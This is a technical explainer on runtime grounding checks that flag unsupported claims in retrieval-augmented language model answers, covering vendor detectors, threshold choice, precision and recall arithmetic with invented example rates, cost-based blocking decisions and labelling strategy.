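# Runtime grounding checks in production: thresholds, latency and cost

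## What a runtime grounding check reads and returns

A runtime grounding check automatically tests whether the documents given to a language model support its answer. It runs before the answer reaches the user, or while the answer is still arriving, and returns a score or a set of marked passages that software can act on immediately. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA all document one. These checks test for unsupported claims, which have no basis in the supplied documents (the source). The companies' product pages mostly call such claims hallucinations, a word that also covers plain factual errors.

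The source usually comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) traces to Lewis and colleagues in 2020. A language model's training data stops at some date and leaves out private documents. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* explains that an application that needs newer or private information has to find the right text and put it in the prompt. The operator first splits its documents into chunks and indexes them, often once for exact keywords and once for meaning. When a question arrives, the system turns it into one or more search queries, retrieves the best-matching chunks and asks the model to answer from them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts seven stages in the whole process. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) set five open-source RAG systems to pass the model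 six chunks of about 512 tokens (words or parts of words) each, or roughly 3,000 tokens in total.

Retrieval reduces unsupported claims but does not eliminate them. In RAGTruth, a benchmark of nearly 18,000 answers, human annotators marked every passage that the source did not support. GPT-4 wrote such passages in 9.3% of its answers, and some weaker models did so in more than half (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, *Grounding Probes*, 2026). All six models in the benchmark date from 2023, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

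### One request, from question to delivery

The open-source project vLLM (2025) describes HaluGate, a check that sits between an application and its model. In its example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The model calls a lookup tool, which returns the years 1887–1889, a height of 330 metres and the location, Paris. But the model answers that the tower dates from 1950 and stands 500 metres tall. Retrieval worked, but the answer contradicts the tool result, which serves here as the retrieved document.

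Before the model answers, a small classifier in HaluGate decides whether the question needs checking. A question about a date does, while a request for a poem about autumn does not. The software stores the question and the tool result. Once the model has answered, a detector reads the source, question and answer and returns any unsupported details, such as "1950" and "500 meters". The software attaches that finding to the response, and a rule the operator wrote beforehand determines what the user sees. If a factual question arrives with no tool result, HaluGate labels the answer as unverified because it has nothing to compare it with.

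The running example is an assistant that gives 10,000 answers a day. Each request comes with an 8,000-token source, well over twice the amount in *From Logs to Faults*, and each answer is 400 tokens long, or about 300 words. The model writes 50 tokens a second, so an answer takes eight seconds to finish, and a check that needs the finished text can't start until then. An assumed 5% of answers, or 500 a day, contain at least one unsupported claim. That rate is set somewhat below GPT-4's on RAGTruth, and an operator would have to measure its own.

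### Supported, true and relevant

AWS's contextual grounding check returns two scores, one for grounding in the source and one for relevance to the user's question, because a response can pass one test and fail the other. An operator can set a minimum for each score. In an example from AWS's documentation page *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the source states that London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo is the capital of Japan, and the user asks for the capital of Japan. "The capital of Japan is London" addresses the question but contradicts the source, so it is relevant but ungrounded. "The capital of UK is London" is correct and grounded, but irrelevant because it doesn't answer the question.

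In this example the grounded statements are also true, but only because the source is right. "Paris is the capital of France" would be true but ungrounded, since AWS counts any new information as ungrounded. And if the source named Osaka as Japan's capital, an answer of Osaka would pass. In a more realistic example from Microsoft's documentation, the source gives an interest rate of 4.5% as of July 2024, the answer gives 5%, and the check flags the 5%. If the rate has risen to 5% since July 2024, the check has flagged a correct answer because the source was out of date.

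*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes claims that the retrieved passages support, claims that they refute, and ungrounded claims, which may be true but have no support in the passages. A refuted claim is an error unless the source is wrong. An ungrounded claim could be an invention or harmless general knowledge, and it's impossible to tell which from the source alone.

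Products also differ in how much support they require. In AWS's Classic tier, even a reasonable inference or a conversational phrase lowers the grounding score, while its Standard tier allows for reasoning. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* requires the source to entail the whole sentence. The same answer can pass one product's check and fail another's even when both work as intended, so comparing their published accuracy requires care.

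### Three kinds of detector

An encoder detector is a small trained classifier. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) joins the source, question and answer into one sequence and runs it through an encoder, a type of language model that labels text instead of writing it. It gives each answer token a probability of being unsupported and merges neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a span. It is trained on the human annotations in RAGTruth, which can be very fine-grained. For example, one source describes the third quartile as splitting off the lowest 75% of the data or the highest 25%. The answer has "highest 75%", and the annotators marked only those two words. The larger version of LettuceDetect has 396 million parameters, few enough to check an answer in about a tenth of a second on a data-centre GPU. HaluGate uses the same design and adds a second small model, which compares each marked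 span with the source and labels it as contradicted, merely unsupported or supported. HaluGate then drops the supported spans as false alarms.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to give a verdict. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* presents the retrieved chunks as evidence and the answer as a hypothesis, and asks the judge for yes or no. The software converts the reply to a score between 0 and 1 and blocks the answer if the score is below 0.5. The example prompt leaves out the user's question, so an answer as short as "1889" gives the judge little to test. Cloud APIM's *Faithfulness (Hallucination detection)* has the judge first break the answer into self-contained statements, then mark each as 1 or 0 against the source. The software computes a score from the marks.

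The judge in OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* searches the operator's document store for support instead of receiving the passages that the model answered from. It can therefore clear a claim that those passages don't support if something else in the store does. Its search can also fail to find a supporting passage.

The third approach uses the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, which are lists of numbers the model computes for each token at each layer. A probe is a simple classifier that takes those numbers as input. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained probes on three tasks in which the model was given a source. The probes beat an expert human annotator at identifying faulty answers on data similar to their training data, but they transferred poorly from one task to another.

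In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) use the same internals but apply a formula instead of a trained classifier. They replace the retrieved documents with random ones and measure how far the model's next-token probabilities shift (E). A small shift suggests that the documents hardly mattered. They also measure how late in the model's layers the final choice of token takes shape (I), which they treat as a sign of reliance on stored knowledge. Each token's score is λI − (1 − λ)E, where λ sets the balance between the two measures, and an answer's score is the average over its tokens. A high score means probable hallucination.

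The probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) score tokens as the model produces them, but they are not grounding checks. They were trained on labels from web search, so they respond to names and dates that are false in the world, whatever the source contains.

A company that rents its model through an API can't run a probe on it, because the API doesn't return the hidden states. Rathmayr and colleagues instead run the probe on the hidden states of an observer, a separate open model that reads the source, question and finished answer but generates no text. They describe every earlier probe as tied to the generating model, which is a little too strong, since Yeh and colleagues and Obeso and colleagues also tested one model on another's output.

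Their paper is useful mainly because it runs several kinds of detector on the same 2,700 RAGTruth answers. It compares them by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unsupported answer as more suspect than a random supported one (0.5 is guessing). The larger LettuceDetect model reached 0.864, the observer probes reached 0.879 to 0.894, and averaging the two kinds of score gave 0.924. Prompting the same observer models as judges gave only 0.418 to 0.728. This is weak evidence against LLM judges in general, because the observers had between 3 and 14 billion parameters and the authors used a single untuned prompt and call the result a lower bound.

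### Scores, claims and spans

Detectors can score a whole answer, score each claim, or mark the specific words that are wrong. AWS and NVIDIA return one score per answer, which would be low for the Eiffel Tower answer but wouldn't show where the errors are. A score per claim would flag the whole sentence, including the correct city, because the false date and height are in the same sentence. Marked spans would flag "1950" and "500 meters" but not "Paris".

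Google Cloud returns a score for each answer and, on request, for each claim, treating each sentence as one claim. In its documentation, the service checks two sentences about the film *Titanic*. The first says that James Cameron directed it, and the second says that it starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. Winslet was in the film but Pitt was not, so the second sentence gets no citation and the answer scores 0.54. The score roughly tracks the fraction of claims with support, so an answer with one false sentence among twenty would still get a high score, near 0.95. The service also marks sentences that need no check, such as "Here is what I found."

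Microsoft's *Quickstart* shows the span form, which returns a yes-or-no flag, the proportion of the text that is ungrounded, and the ungrounded words. AWS, Google Cloud and NVIDIA give higher scores to better-grounded answers. Microsoft's proportion rises as more of the text is ungrounded, and OpenAI's confidence rises as the answer looks less supported. Raising the threshold therefore makes the Amazon check stricter and the OpenAI check more lenient.

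### After a flag

Blocking, the crudest response, withholds the answer and sends a prepared message instead. It needs only one score per answer, but every false alarm is visible to the user, who gets a refusal in place of a good answer.

A system that issues a warning still returns the answer. vLLM can write the warning into the text or put it in a response header, a machine-readable line sent with the answer that users see only if the application displays it. The header can carry the flagged spans and their severity, so an application could block contradictions, send merely unsupported claims to a human reviewer and highlight the doubtful words, which a single score for the whole answer would not allow.

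The most extensive output is a rewritten version of the text. In Microsoft's example, the source names a patient as Jane but the summary calls her Kevin, and an optional correction feature changes the name to Jane. Rewriting suits names and version numbers, but it treats the source as correct. In the interest-rate case above, the software would replace 5% with 4.5% whether or not 4.5% was the right figure.

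The mildest option, which both AWS and vLLM support, is to log the finding and deliver the answer unchanged. Users still receive any ungrounded answers, but before turning on refusals, the operator can collect scores on real traffic and see how many answers a given threshold would have flagged.

### Counting the errors

Suppose that the assistant in the running example gets a check that flags 80% of the unsupported answers and 5% of the supported ones. Both rates are invented for the arithmetic. One day then looks like this:

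| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Supported answers | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| All answers | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

The 475 supported answers the check flags are false alarms, and the 100 unsupported answers it passes are misses. Recall is the share of unsupported answers that the check flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 400 of 875, or 46%. Prevalence is the share of all answers that contain an unsupported claim before any checking, here 5%.

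Recall and precision need to be read together. On RAGTruth, Kovács and Recski list a recall of 97.9% and a precision of 46.9% for a prompted GPT-4 Turbo, so it caught nearly everything, but more than half of its flags were wrong. Their own larger detector had a recall of 78.1% and a precision of 80.4%.

Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of answers that are unsupported. OpenAI measures its check on 300 statements, half of which are unsupported or contradicted. If half of the assistant's 10,000 answers were unsupported, the invented check would correctly flag 4,000 and raise 250 false alarms, for a precision of 94%. At a prevalence of 5%, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, precision would be 46%.

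## How a threshold sets the rates of false alarms and misses

The hypothetical check flagged 80% of unsupported answers and 5% of supported ones, and moving its threshold would change both rates. A detector gives most supported answers high groundedness scores and most unsupported answers low ones, but the two groups' scores overlap. For example, a supported answer can score low because it draws an inference, and an unsupported one can score high because only a date is wrong. Any threshold therefore misclassifies some of the answers in the overlap.

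Suppose that the assistant's check flags every answer that scores below the threshold. With invented rates at three settings, one day looks like this:

| Flag answers below | Unsupported answers caught | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300 | 200 | 190 | 61% |
| 0.7 | 400 | 100 | 475 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 475 | 25 | 1,900 | 20% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 catches 100 more unsupported answers and adds 285 false alarms, or about three per extra catch. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 catches only 75 more and adds 1,425 false alarms, or 19 per extra catch. The number of false alarms per extra catch rises because the unsupported answers still getting through have scores much like those of good answers.

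A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off. It plots recall on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate (the share of supported answers that the check flags) on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. The table gives three points: 60% recall at a 2% false-alarm rate, 80% at 5% and 95% at 20%. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the check flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal line between those corners.

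Changing the threshold moves the operator to a different point on the ROC curve. Only a better detector or a cleaner source raises the curve itself. AUROC, the ranking measure used above to compare detectors, is the area under this curve, so it covers every threshold, including many that nobody would use. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on 5% of good answers cares about the far left of the curve, where two detectors with the same AUROC can differ a lot.

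### What the documented numbers apply to

Four of the documented checks have starting thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8, but the checks differ more than these values suggest. The per-token setting in the table comes from vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, which describes HaluGate.

| Check | Starting value | What the number measures | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 0.7 | How well the source supports the whole answer | Blocks more answers |
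| OpenAI | 0.7 | Confidence that the text contains an unsupported claim | Flags fewer answers |
| Google Cloud | 0.6 | Confidence that a passage supports a claim | Gives fewer, stronger citations |
| vLLM | 0.8 | Confidence that a single token is unsupported | Marks fewer tokens |

In practice, the direction of the scale matters most. A team that switches from Amazon's check to OpenAI's and raises the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 to catch more errors will catch fewer, because OpenAI's check flags fewer answers at a higher threshold. OpenAI recommends 0.8 to 0.9 to avoid borderline flags and 0.6 to catch subtler errors. Subtracting the threshold from 1 doesn't give an equivalent setting, because two detectors can score the same answer quite differently even when their scales run the same way.

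Even within Amazon's service, the same threshold can block different answers depending on the tier. The threshold can be anything from 0 to 0.99 (a setting of 1 would block everything), and AWS suggests 0.7 only for conversational and reasoning uses on its Standard tier. The same response can score differently on the Classic tier, so AWS tells operators to retest their thresholds on their own data when they switch. Operators can also switch by accident, because a configuration update that leaves out the tier resets it to Classic. The threshold stays at 0.7, but Classic gives answers lower scores for inferences that Standard accepts, so the service would probably block more good answers.

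Amazon's service blocks an answer that scores below either the grounding minimum or the relevance minimum. An operator who sets both to 0.7 and sees too many blocked answers needs to check which score caused the blocks before changing the grounding threshold.

Google's 0.6 threshold sets how strong a match must be before the service cites a passage for a claim. It doesn't block answers, so an application that wants to withhold them has to set its own cut-off on the support score for the whole answer. In one of Google Cloud's examples, two correct sentences about *Titanic*, both with citations, get 0.95. An answer with one false sentence among twenty would score about the same, so no cut-off on that score could separate the correct answer from the one with an error. The scores for individual claims would be a better basis for blocking.

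Microsoft returns the proportion of an answer that is ungrounded. A threshold of 0.7 on that proportion would let through an answer that was two-thirds ungrounded. A single wrong interest rate in a 300-word answer would raise the proportion only slightly above zero, so an operator who wants to catch such errors would use the yes-or-no flag instead.

HaluGate applies its 0.8 threshold to each token, and one token above it is enough to produce a flagged span. A small false-alarm rate per token can therefore become a large one per answer, especially when answers are long. If every supported token had a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, the detector would flag a third of all fully supported 400-token answers. The true figure would be lower, because the scores of neighbouring tokens tend to rise together.

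vLLM is frank about how well the token detector does alone. It misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its flags are wrong. The second model, which removes false alarms, has its own confidence threshold of 0.9. It only sees spans that the detector has already marked, so it can't recover the missed half. Lowering the 0.8 would recover some of them and leave the second model with more to throw out.

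### OpenAI's published accuracy

OpenAI publishes the fullest accuracy figures of these companies for a check of this kind. The source was a 3 MB store of 15 financial filings from Microsoft, Oracle and Ford, and larger stores gave somewhat different results. The test set had 300 statements about revenue, staff numbers, executives and the like. Half were clearly contradicted or completely unsupported by the filings. The other half were either supported or contained nothing to check. Four models served as the judge:

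| Judge | AUROC | Precision at recall 0.80 | Precision at recall 0.90 | Precision at recall 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 0.934 | 81.3% | 81.3% | 77.0% |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.876 | 80.6% | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.870 | 78.5% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| gpt-5 | 0.854 | 73.2% | 68.6% | 67.0% |

The biggest model here did worst, so paying for a stronger general model doesn't guarantee a better check. All four models date from 2025, and newer judges may do better. The table also shows that AUROC is a weak guide to performance at a particular threshold. gpt-5-mini has by far the highest AUROC, but at a recall of 0.95 its precision is slightly lower than that of both gpt-4.1 models. The difference is four or five false alarms among 150 statements, which is too few to rank the models but enough to show that gpt-5-mini's large lead disappears at this recall.

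The table lists recall levels without the confidence thresholds that produced them, so an operator who starts at the recommended 0.7 can't look up what recall to expect. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* computes the same measures on an operator's own labelled examples.

### From the benchmark to 10,000 answers a day

The 80.6% precision comes from a test set in which half the statements are unsupported. In the running example, gpt-4.1-mini at a recall of 0.80 would flag 120 of the 150 unsupported statements. If those 120 are 80.6% of all its flags, it would raise about 149 flags, of which 29 are false alarms. With 150 supported statements, that is a false-alarm rate of about 19%.

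The recall and the false-alarm rate each describe one group of answers, so they carry over to a different mix as long as the answers within each group are of the same kind. Precision doesn't carry over. With prevalence π, recall R and false-alarm rate F,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

At a prevalence of 5%, the check catches 400 of the 500 unsupported answers and flags about 1,830 of the 9,500 good ones. Precision falls from 81% to 18%. The same conversion at a recall of 0.95 gives the right-hand column:

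| gpt-4.1-mini, per day | At recall 0.80 | At recall 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 19% | 25% |
| Unsupported answers caught | 400 | 475 |
| Misses | 100 | 25 |
| False alarms | 1,830 | 2,410 |
| Precision | 18% | 16% |

The stricter setting catches 75 more unsupported answers and adds about 580 false alarms, or nearly eight for each extra catch. At a recall of 0.80, the other judges would also raise many false alarms, about 1,750 a day for gpt-5-mini and about 2,780 for gpt-5.

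The check is about four times as likely to flag an unsupported answer as a supported one (80% against 19%), so a flag multiplies the odds that an answer is unsupported by about four. Those odds rise from 1:1 to about 4:1 in the benchmark, and from 1:19 to about 4:19 in the running example. For half of the flags in the running example to be right at the same prevalence and recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 4%.

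Reducing the assistant's unsupported answers therefore lowers the check's precision. If a better model cut them from 5% to 1%, the same check at the same threshold would still flag 19% of good answers, and only about 4% of all its flags would be right. If 20% of answers were unsupported, half of the flags would be right.

### How far to trust the converted figures

These numbers are rough, partly because the benchmark has only 150 good statements. Sampling error alone means the 19% false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 26%. That would mean 1,200 to 2,400 false alarms a day and a precision between 14% and 25%, so most flags would still be wrong.

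The identical precisions in OpenAI's table also warn that error rates may not change smoothly as the threshold moves. TensorFlow's standard implementation of the measure, *tfma.metrics.PrecisionAtRecall*, returns the highest precision among thresholds where recall is at least the stated level. If OpenAI computed its figures in the same way, the three identical entries for gpt-4.1 most likely all come from one threshold with a recall of at least 0.95. This could happen if the judge's confidence took only a few distinct values, such as 0.9 and 0.95 for nearly every answer. The ROC curve would then have only a few real points, joined by straight lines. An operator could move the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 with no effect, then move it slightly further and lose many flags.

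The default model's figures support the same conclusion. With exactly 120 correct flags, no whole number of false alarms gives a precision that rounds to 80.6%. If the judge scored all 300 statements, the nearest fit is 125 correct flags and 30 false ones, a recall of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. The other whole-number fits give between 8 and 10 false alarms per extra catch at the stricter setting, instead of nearly 8. This correction is smaller than the sampling error.

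What worries me less than it might is rounding; the larger gap is between the statements and real answers.

OpenAI tested single statements, whereas the assistant writes answers of about 300 words. A longer answer contains more claims for the judge to misread, which could increase false alarms, and a single wrong detail is easier to miss among twenty correct ones. The benchmark's bad statements were also clearly bad, and some of its good ones contained nothing to check. Both choices make the test easier than real traffic, so the converted figures probably overstate the check's accuracy. An operator can find the actual rates only by measuring them on its own answers.

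### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Whether eight false alarms are a fair price for one more catch depends on what each error costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the general rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that an answer is unsupported, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Flagging the answer does harm only if it was good, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. Delivering it does harm only if it was bad, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

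p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

Suppose an assistant answers office IT questions, and withholding a good answer costs $1 of somebody's time while a bad answer costs $2. The software should block an answer when the probability that it is unsupported exceeds 1/(1 + 2), or about 33%. If the assistant instead looks up drug doses for pharmacists, withholding a good answer might still cost $1, because the pharmacist has to open the reference book, but a bad answer might cost $100 on average. The threshold then drops to 1/101, or about 1%. Nearly all the answers just above that threshold are fine, but it is still right to block them because a bad one costs so much more. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

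All of these costs must be measured from the same baseline, and Elkan points out that the costs in a widely used loan dataset are not. With blocking, the natural baseline is a refusal, since the user gets one whether the blocked answer was good or bad. The cost of a miss is then the harm of a bad answer compared with a refusal. An operator who compares the bad answer with a good one will count the lost value of the good answer twice and set the threshold too low. The cost of a miss should also be an average over all unsupported answers, many of which contain harmless and even true additions.

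The action taken after a flag changes the costs as much as the subject does. A warning leaves the answer in place, so a false alarm might cost 10 cents of needless doubt instead of $1. But some users will ignore the warning. If it prevents half of the harm, the benefit of flagging a bad IT answer is $1 instead of $2, and the threshold becomes 0.10/(0.10 + 1.00), or about 9%. Applying all of these invented costs to the converted gpt-4.1-mini rates gives the following daily totals:

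| Policy | IT assistant | Drug-dose assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver everything unchecked | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Block flagged answers, recall 0.80 | $2,030 | $11,830 |
| Block flagged answers, recall 0.95 | $2,460 | $4,910 |
| Warn on flagged answers, recall 0.80 | $780 | $30,180 |
| Warn on flagged answers, recall 0.95 | $770 | $26,490 |
| Withhold every answer | $9,500 | $9,500 |

For the IT assistant, blocking on this check is worse than having no check, because the 1,830 needless refusals do more harm than the 400 bad answers it catches would. Using the same detector to show warnings is slightly better than having no check. The drug-dose assistant needs blocking at the strict setting. At the looser setting, it would be better for it to answer nothing at all, which suggests that the operator should decide whether to use the assistant for that job before considering thresholds.

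The totals for warnings are probably too favorable. At a recall of 0.80, the assistant would put a warning on 22% of its answers, and more than four in five of those warnings would be false alarms. Users who notice this will stop reading the warnings, and the share of harm that a warning prevents will fall well below the assumed half.

An operator can also use both warnings and blocking, with a threshold for each. With the IT assistant's costs, the cheapest policy is to deliver an answer when the probability is below 9%, warn when it is between 9% and 47%, and block above 47%.

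### When the score is not a probability

The rule needs p to be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the answers given a probability of 30% are unsupported. A score between 0 and 1 isn't necessarily calibrated, and one that is calibrated on one set of answers loses its calibration on a set with a different prevalence of unsupported answers. Elkan proves a formula that corrects for this when only the prevalence has changed. If half of the statements in a benchmark are unsupported but 5% are in traffic, the formula divides the odds by 19, so a probability of 90% in the benchmark becomes 32%, and 70% becomes 11%.

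If OpenAI's confidence were calibrated on its own benchmark, the suggested starting value of 0.7 would suit an operator in the running example for whom a miss is about eight times as bad as a false alarm. There is no particular reason to think it is calibrated, and a score with few distinct values is less likely to be. Still, any fixed default implies an assumption about prevalence and about how bad misses are relative to false alarms, whether or not anyone intended it.

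A badly calibrated score can still put answers in the right order. Elkan makes this point about naive Bayes classifiers, an older, simpler kind of model whose probabilities cluster near 0 and 1 but tend to rank cases well. The remedy is to keep the ranking and find the threshold by experiment. In an example from LMU Munich teaching slides, the formula put the threshold for a set of loan applications at 0.75, but the threshold with the lowest measured cost was far from that.

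The operator needs only counts for this experiment, and makes the threshold stricter one step at a time until the extra false alarms per extra catch exceed C_miss/C_FA. Raising recall from 0.80 to 0.95 adds about eight false alarms per extra catch. That step is well worth taking for the drug-dose assistant, where the ratio is 100, but not for an IT assistant that blocks flagged answers, where it is 2.

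## Choosing a threshold from labelled data and keeping it valid

The counts of false alarms and misses needed to set a threshold have to come from people who read the operator's own answers. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Turn the check on without blocking, and log every score with its question, source and answer. The AWS setting for this is the action NONE.
2. After a week or so, sort the logged answers into bands by score and draw a random sample from each band.
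3. Have people label each sampled answer as supported or unsupported without seeing its score.
4. Weight each label by the number of logged answers it stands for, which restores the traffic mix.
5. Compute recall and the false-alarm rate at every candidate threshold from the weighted labels, and plot both.
6. Choose a threshold, either to reach a target recall or by comparing the costs of the two errors.
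7. Try that threshold on labelled answers that played no part in choosing it, and turn on blocking only if the error rates hold up.

Labels are the expensive part. If it takes ten minutes to check an answer against an 8,000-token source, 2,000 labels take about 330 hours.

### How many labels

A plain random sample of 2,000 of the assistant's answers would contain about 1,900 supported and 100 unsupported. That is enough supported answers to measure a 5% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point, but only enough unsupported ones to measure 80% recall to within about 8 points (the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100)). The check could therefore be missing anywhere from 60 to 140 unsupported answers a day. Cutting the margin to 4 points would take four times as many labels.

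Most of the 2,000 labels go to high-scoring answers, nearly all of which are fine. Sampling by score moves some of those labels to lower-scoring answers. The three invented thresholds from the previous section divide a day's answers into four bands. The table shows two ways to distribute 2,000 labels among these bands, using answers from several days of logs.

| Groundedness score | Answers a day | Unsupported | Labels, even split | Labels, placed to measure recall |
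|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 490 | 300 (61%) | 500 | 140 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 385 | 100 (26%) | 500 | 100 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 1,500 | 75 (5%) | 500 | 750 |
| Above 0.9 | 7,625 | 25 (0.3%) | 500 | 1,010 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the even split measures precision to within 3 points, compared with 7 for a random sample. It doesn't improve the margin for recall, which stays at nearly 8 points. Recall is uncertain mainly because the misses are hard to count, and they are in the two upper bands, which get only half of the labels in the even split. The split in the last column measures recall to within 6 points. A random sample would need about 3,300 labels to match that, so sampling by score needs 40% fewer labels here.

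Content moderators have the same problem with rare toxic comments. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) simulated a filter on 1.7 million comments. Of the comments it let through, 4.1% were toxic, and they estimated this share to within a fifth. Sampling by score reduced the number of labels needed by up to half, though the worst methods gave no reduction. They recommend dividing the items into score bands with equal numbers of items, then labelling a small pilot sample from each band to find where more labels will help most. A poor score makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still decide every label.

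An even split can work well if the classifier is good enough. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) uses a classifier to find paragraphs about wages, and most of them score above 0.9 and very few below 0.6. Taking 60 labels from each of ten score bands reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. A grounding check with many of its misses scattered among high scores would gain less. Other methods pick the most informative items one at a time. In *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), these needed fewer labels than random or banded sampling on five of six datasets.

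The weights matter whatever the split. If the operator forgot them after the even split, recall would appear to be 94% instead of 80%, and the false-alarm rate 37% instead of 5%. *Agile Modeling* (2023), which describes building image classifiers, warns that labels from a very large low-score band get extreme weights, and its team chose to leave the weights out. Leaving them out is reasonable for comparing two classifiers, but an operator needs them to estimate how many bad answers get through.

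### Labels that people disagree on

Large weights magnify labelling mistakes. If labellers wrongly mark 1% of the supported answers above 0.9 as unsupported, they add 76 apparent misses a day to the 100 real ones, and measured recall drops from 80% to 69%. The remedy that takes the least work is to reread every answer that the check passed but labellers marked "unsupported", which here means about 50 answers.

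Real labellers make far more mistakes than that. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained 18 people over two rounds to label TRIVIA+, a set of answers with long sources. A single labeller was still right only about 77% of the time, but when two agreed, their label was right 89% of the time. In the first round of labelling, the team therefore assigned two labellers to each sentence and, if they disagreed, added two more, then another two.

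When few answers are unsupported, raw agreement can be high by chance. Two people who each marked a random 5% of answers as unsupported would agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *ragR* (2026), two annotators agreed on 95% to 96% of statements, but kappa was only 0.60 to 0.75. In one experiment, the automatic check in the same package agreed with the annotators on 93% of statements, but kappa was −0.01, so the check was no better than chance at picking out the few unsupported statements.

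Clearer instructions help annotators agree. The first pilots for *MEMERAG* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, produced an agreement of 0.45 on a similar chance-corrected scale. Adding a "challenging to determine" label and a flow chart, among other changes, raised it to 0.81. Some errors are easy to overlook. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original RAGTruth labels with a refined set and finds 676 answers that the original annotators had labelled clean. In one disputed answer, the source counts 100 people, of whom 95 are passengers and 5 are crew, and the model writes "100 passengers and 5 crew." If annotators and the detector both miss errors like this, the measured recall will be too high.

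Disagreement between labellers also limits how precisely an operator can measure a check. People labelling answers for *INTRYGUE* (2026) agreed with each other 81% of the time, and with an AI labeller just as often. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 84% balanced accuracy for its best judge and attributes part of the shortfall to disputed human labels. Suppose that 20 of an operator's 100 unsupported answers are disputed, and the check catches 72 of the clear 80 but only 8 of the disputed 20. Recall is 90% if the disputed answers are excluded and 80% if they are included, and more labels won't settle which figure is right. The operator has to decide what counts as unsupported, and it's sensible to report both figures.

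A language model labels much faster than people do, but evaluating another model against its labels can make that model look much better than it is. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that an LLM judge had an F1 score (a single figure combining precision and recall) of 0.93 against labels made by an LLM, but 0.69 against human labels.

### Testing the threshold on new answers

If the operator picks the loosest threshold that catches 80 of 100 labelled unsupported answers, the true recall is about as likely to be a little below 80% as above it. Measuring recall on the same labels used to choose the threshold biases the estimate upward. This bias is small when the operator tunes a single number, but it grows with every other choice made on those labels. If ten judge prompts all had a true recall of 80%, and the operator tested each on its own 100 unsupported answers, the best of them would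 score about 86% on average. On a shared test set the excess would be smaller, because the prompts would fail on many of the same answers, but the best score would still be partly luck and would overstate performance on new answers.

Testing on held-out answers removes this bias, but splitting 2,000 random labels in half leaves only about 50 unsupported answers in each half, enough to measure a recall of 80% to within 11 points. It may be better to choose the threshold on all 2,000 labels and confirm it on the following month's labels, which the operator will need anyway to notice changes.

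A related experiment gives some idea of how well thresholds carry over to new data. In *When Should Active RAG Retrieve?*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026) set thresholds so that a system would use retrieved documents for 50% of questions, then applied them to new questions. Usage went above 50% in 29% to 66% of trials, depending on the dataset, but a target with no safety margin should be exceeded about half the time, and most of the average errors were under three points.

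They also tested a safety margin of √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of labelled examples and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For recall, n counts only the unsupported answers. With 100 unsupported answers and δ at 10%, the margin is 12 points, so an operator who needs 80% recall would choose a threshold that catches 92 of the 100. The margin is deliberately conservative, and the stricter threshold causes more false alarms.

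### Does a score of 0.7 mean 70%?

The invented check's scores are not calibrated. If they were, about 70% of the answers scoring 0.7 would be supported. In the table above, 74% of the answers scoring between 0.5 and 0.7 are supported, as are 95% of those scoring between 0.7 and 0.9.

Real scores can be much further off. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared six open models' confidence in their outputs with their accuracy on tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. The average gap ranged from 5 to 61 percentage points, and the models were most overconfident on the tasks where they made the most mistakes.

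Platt scaling is a common repair. It uses the weighted labels to fit an S-shaped curve that converts a score s into a probability p that the answer is unsupported:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs)).

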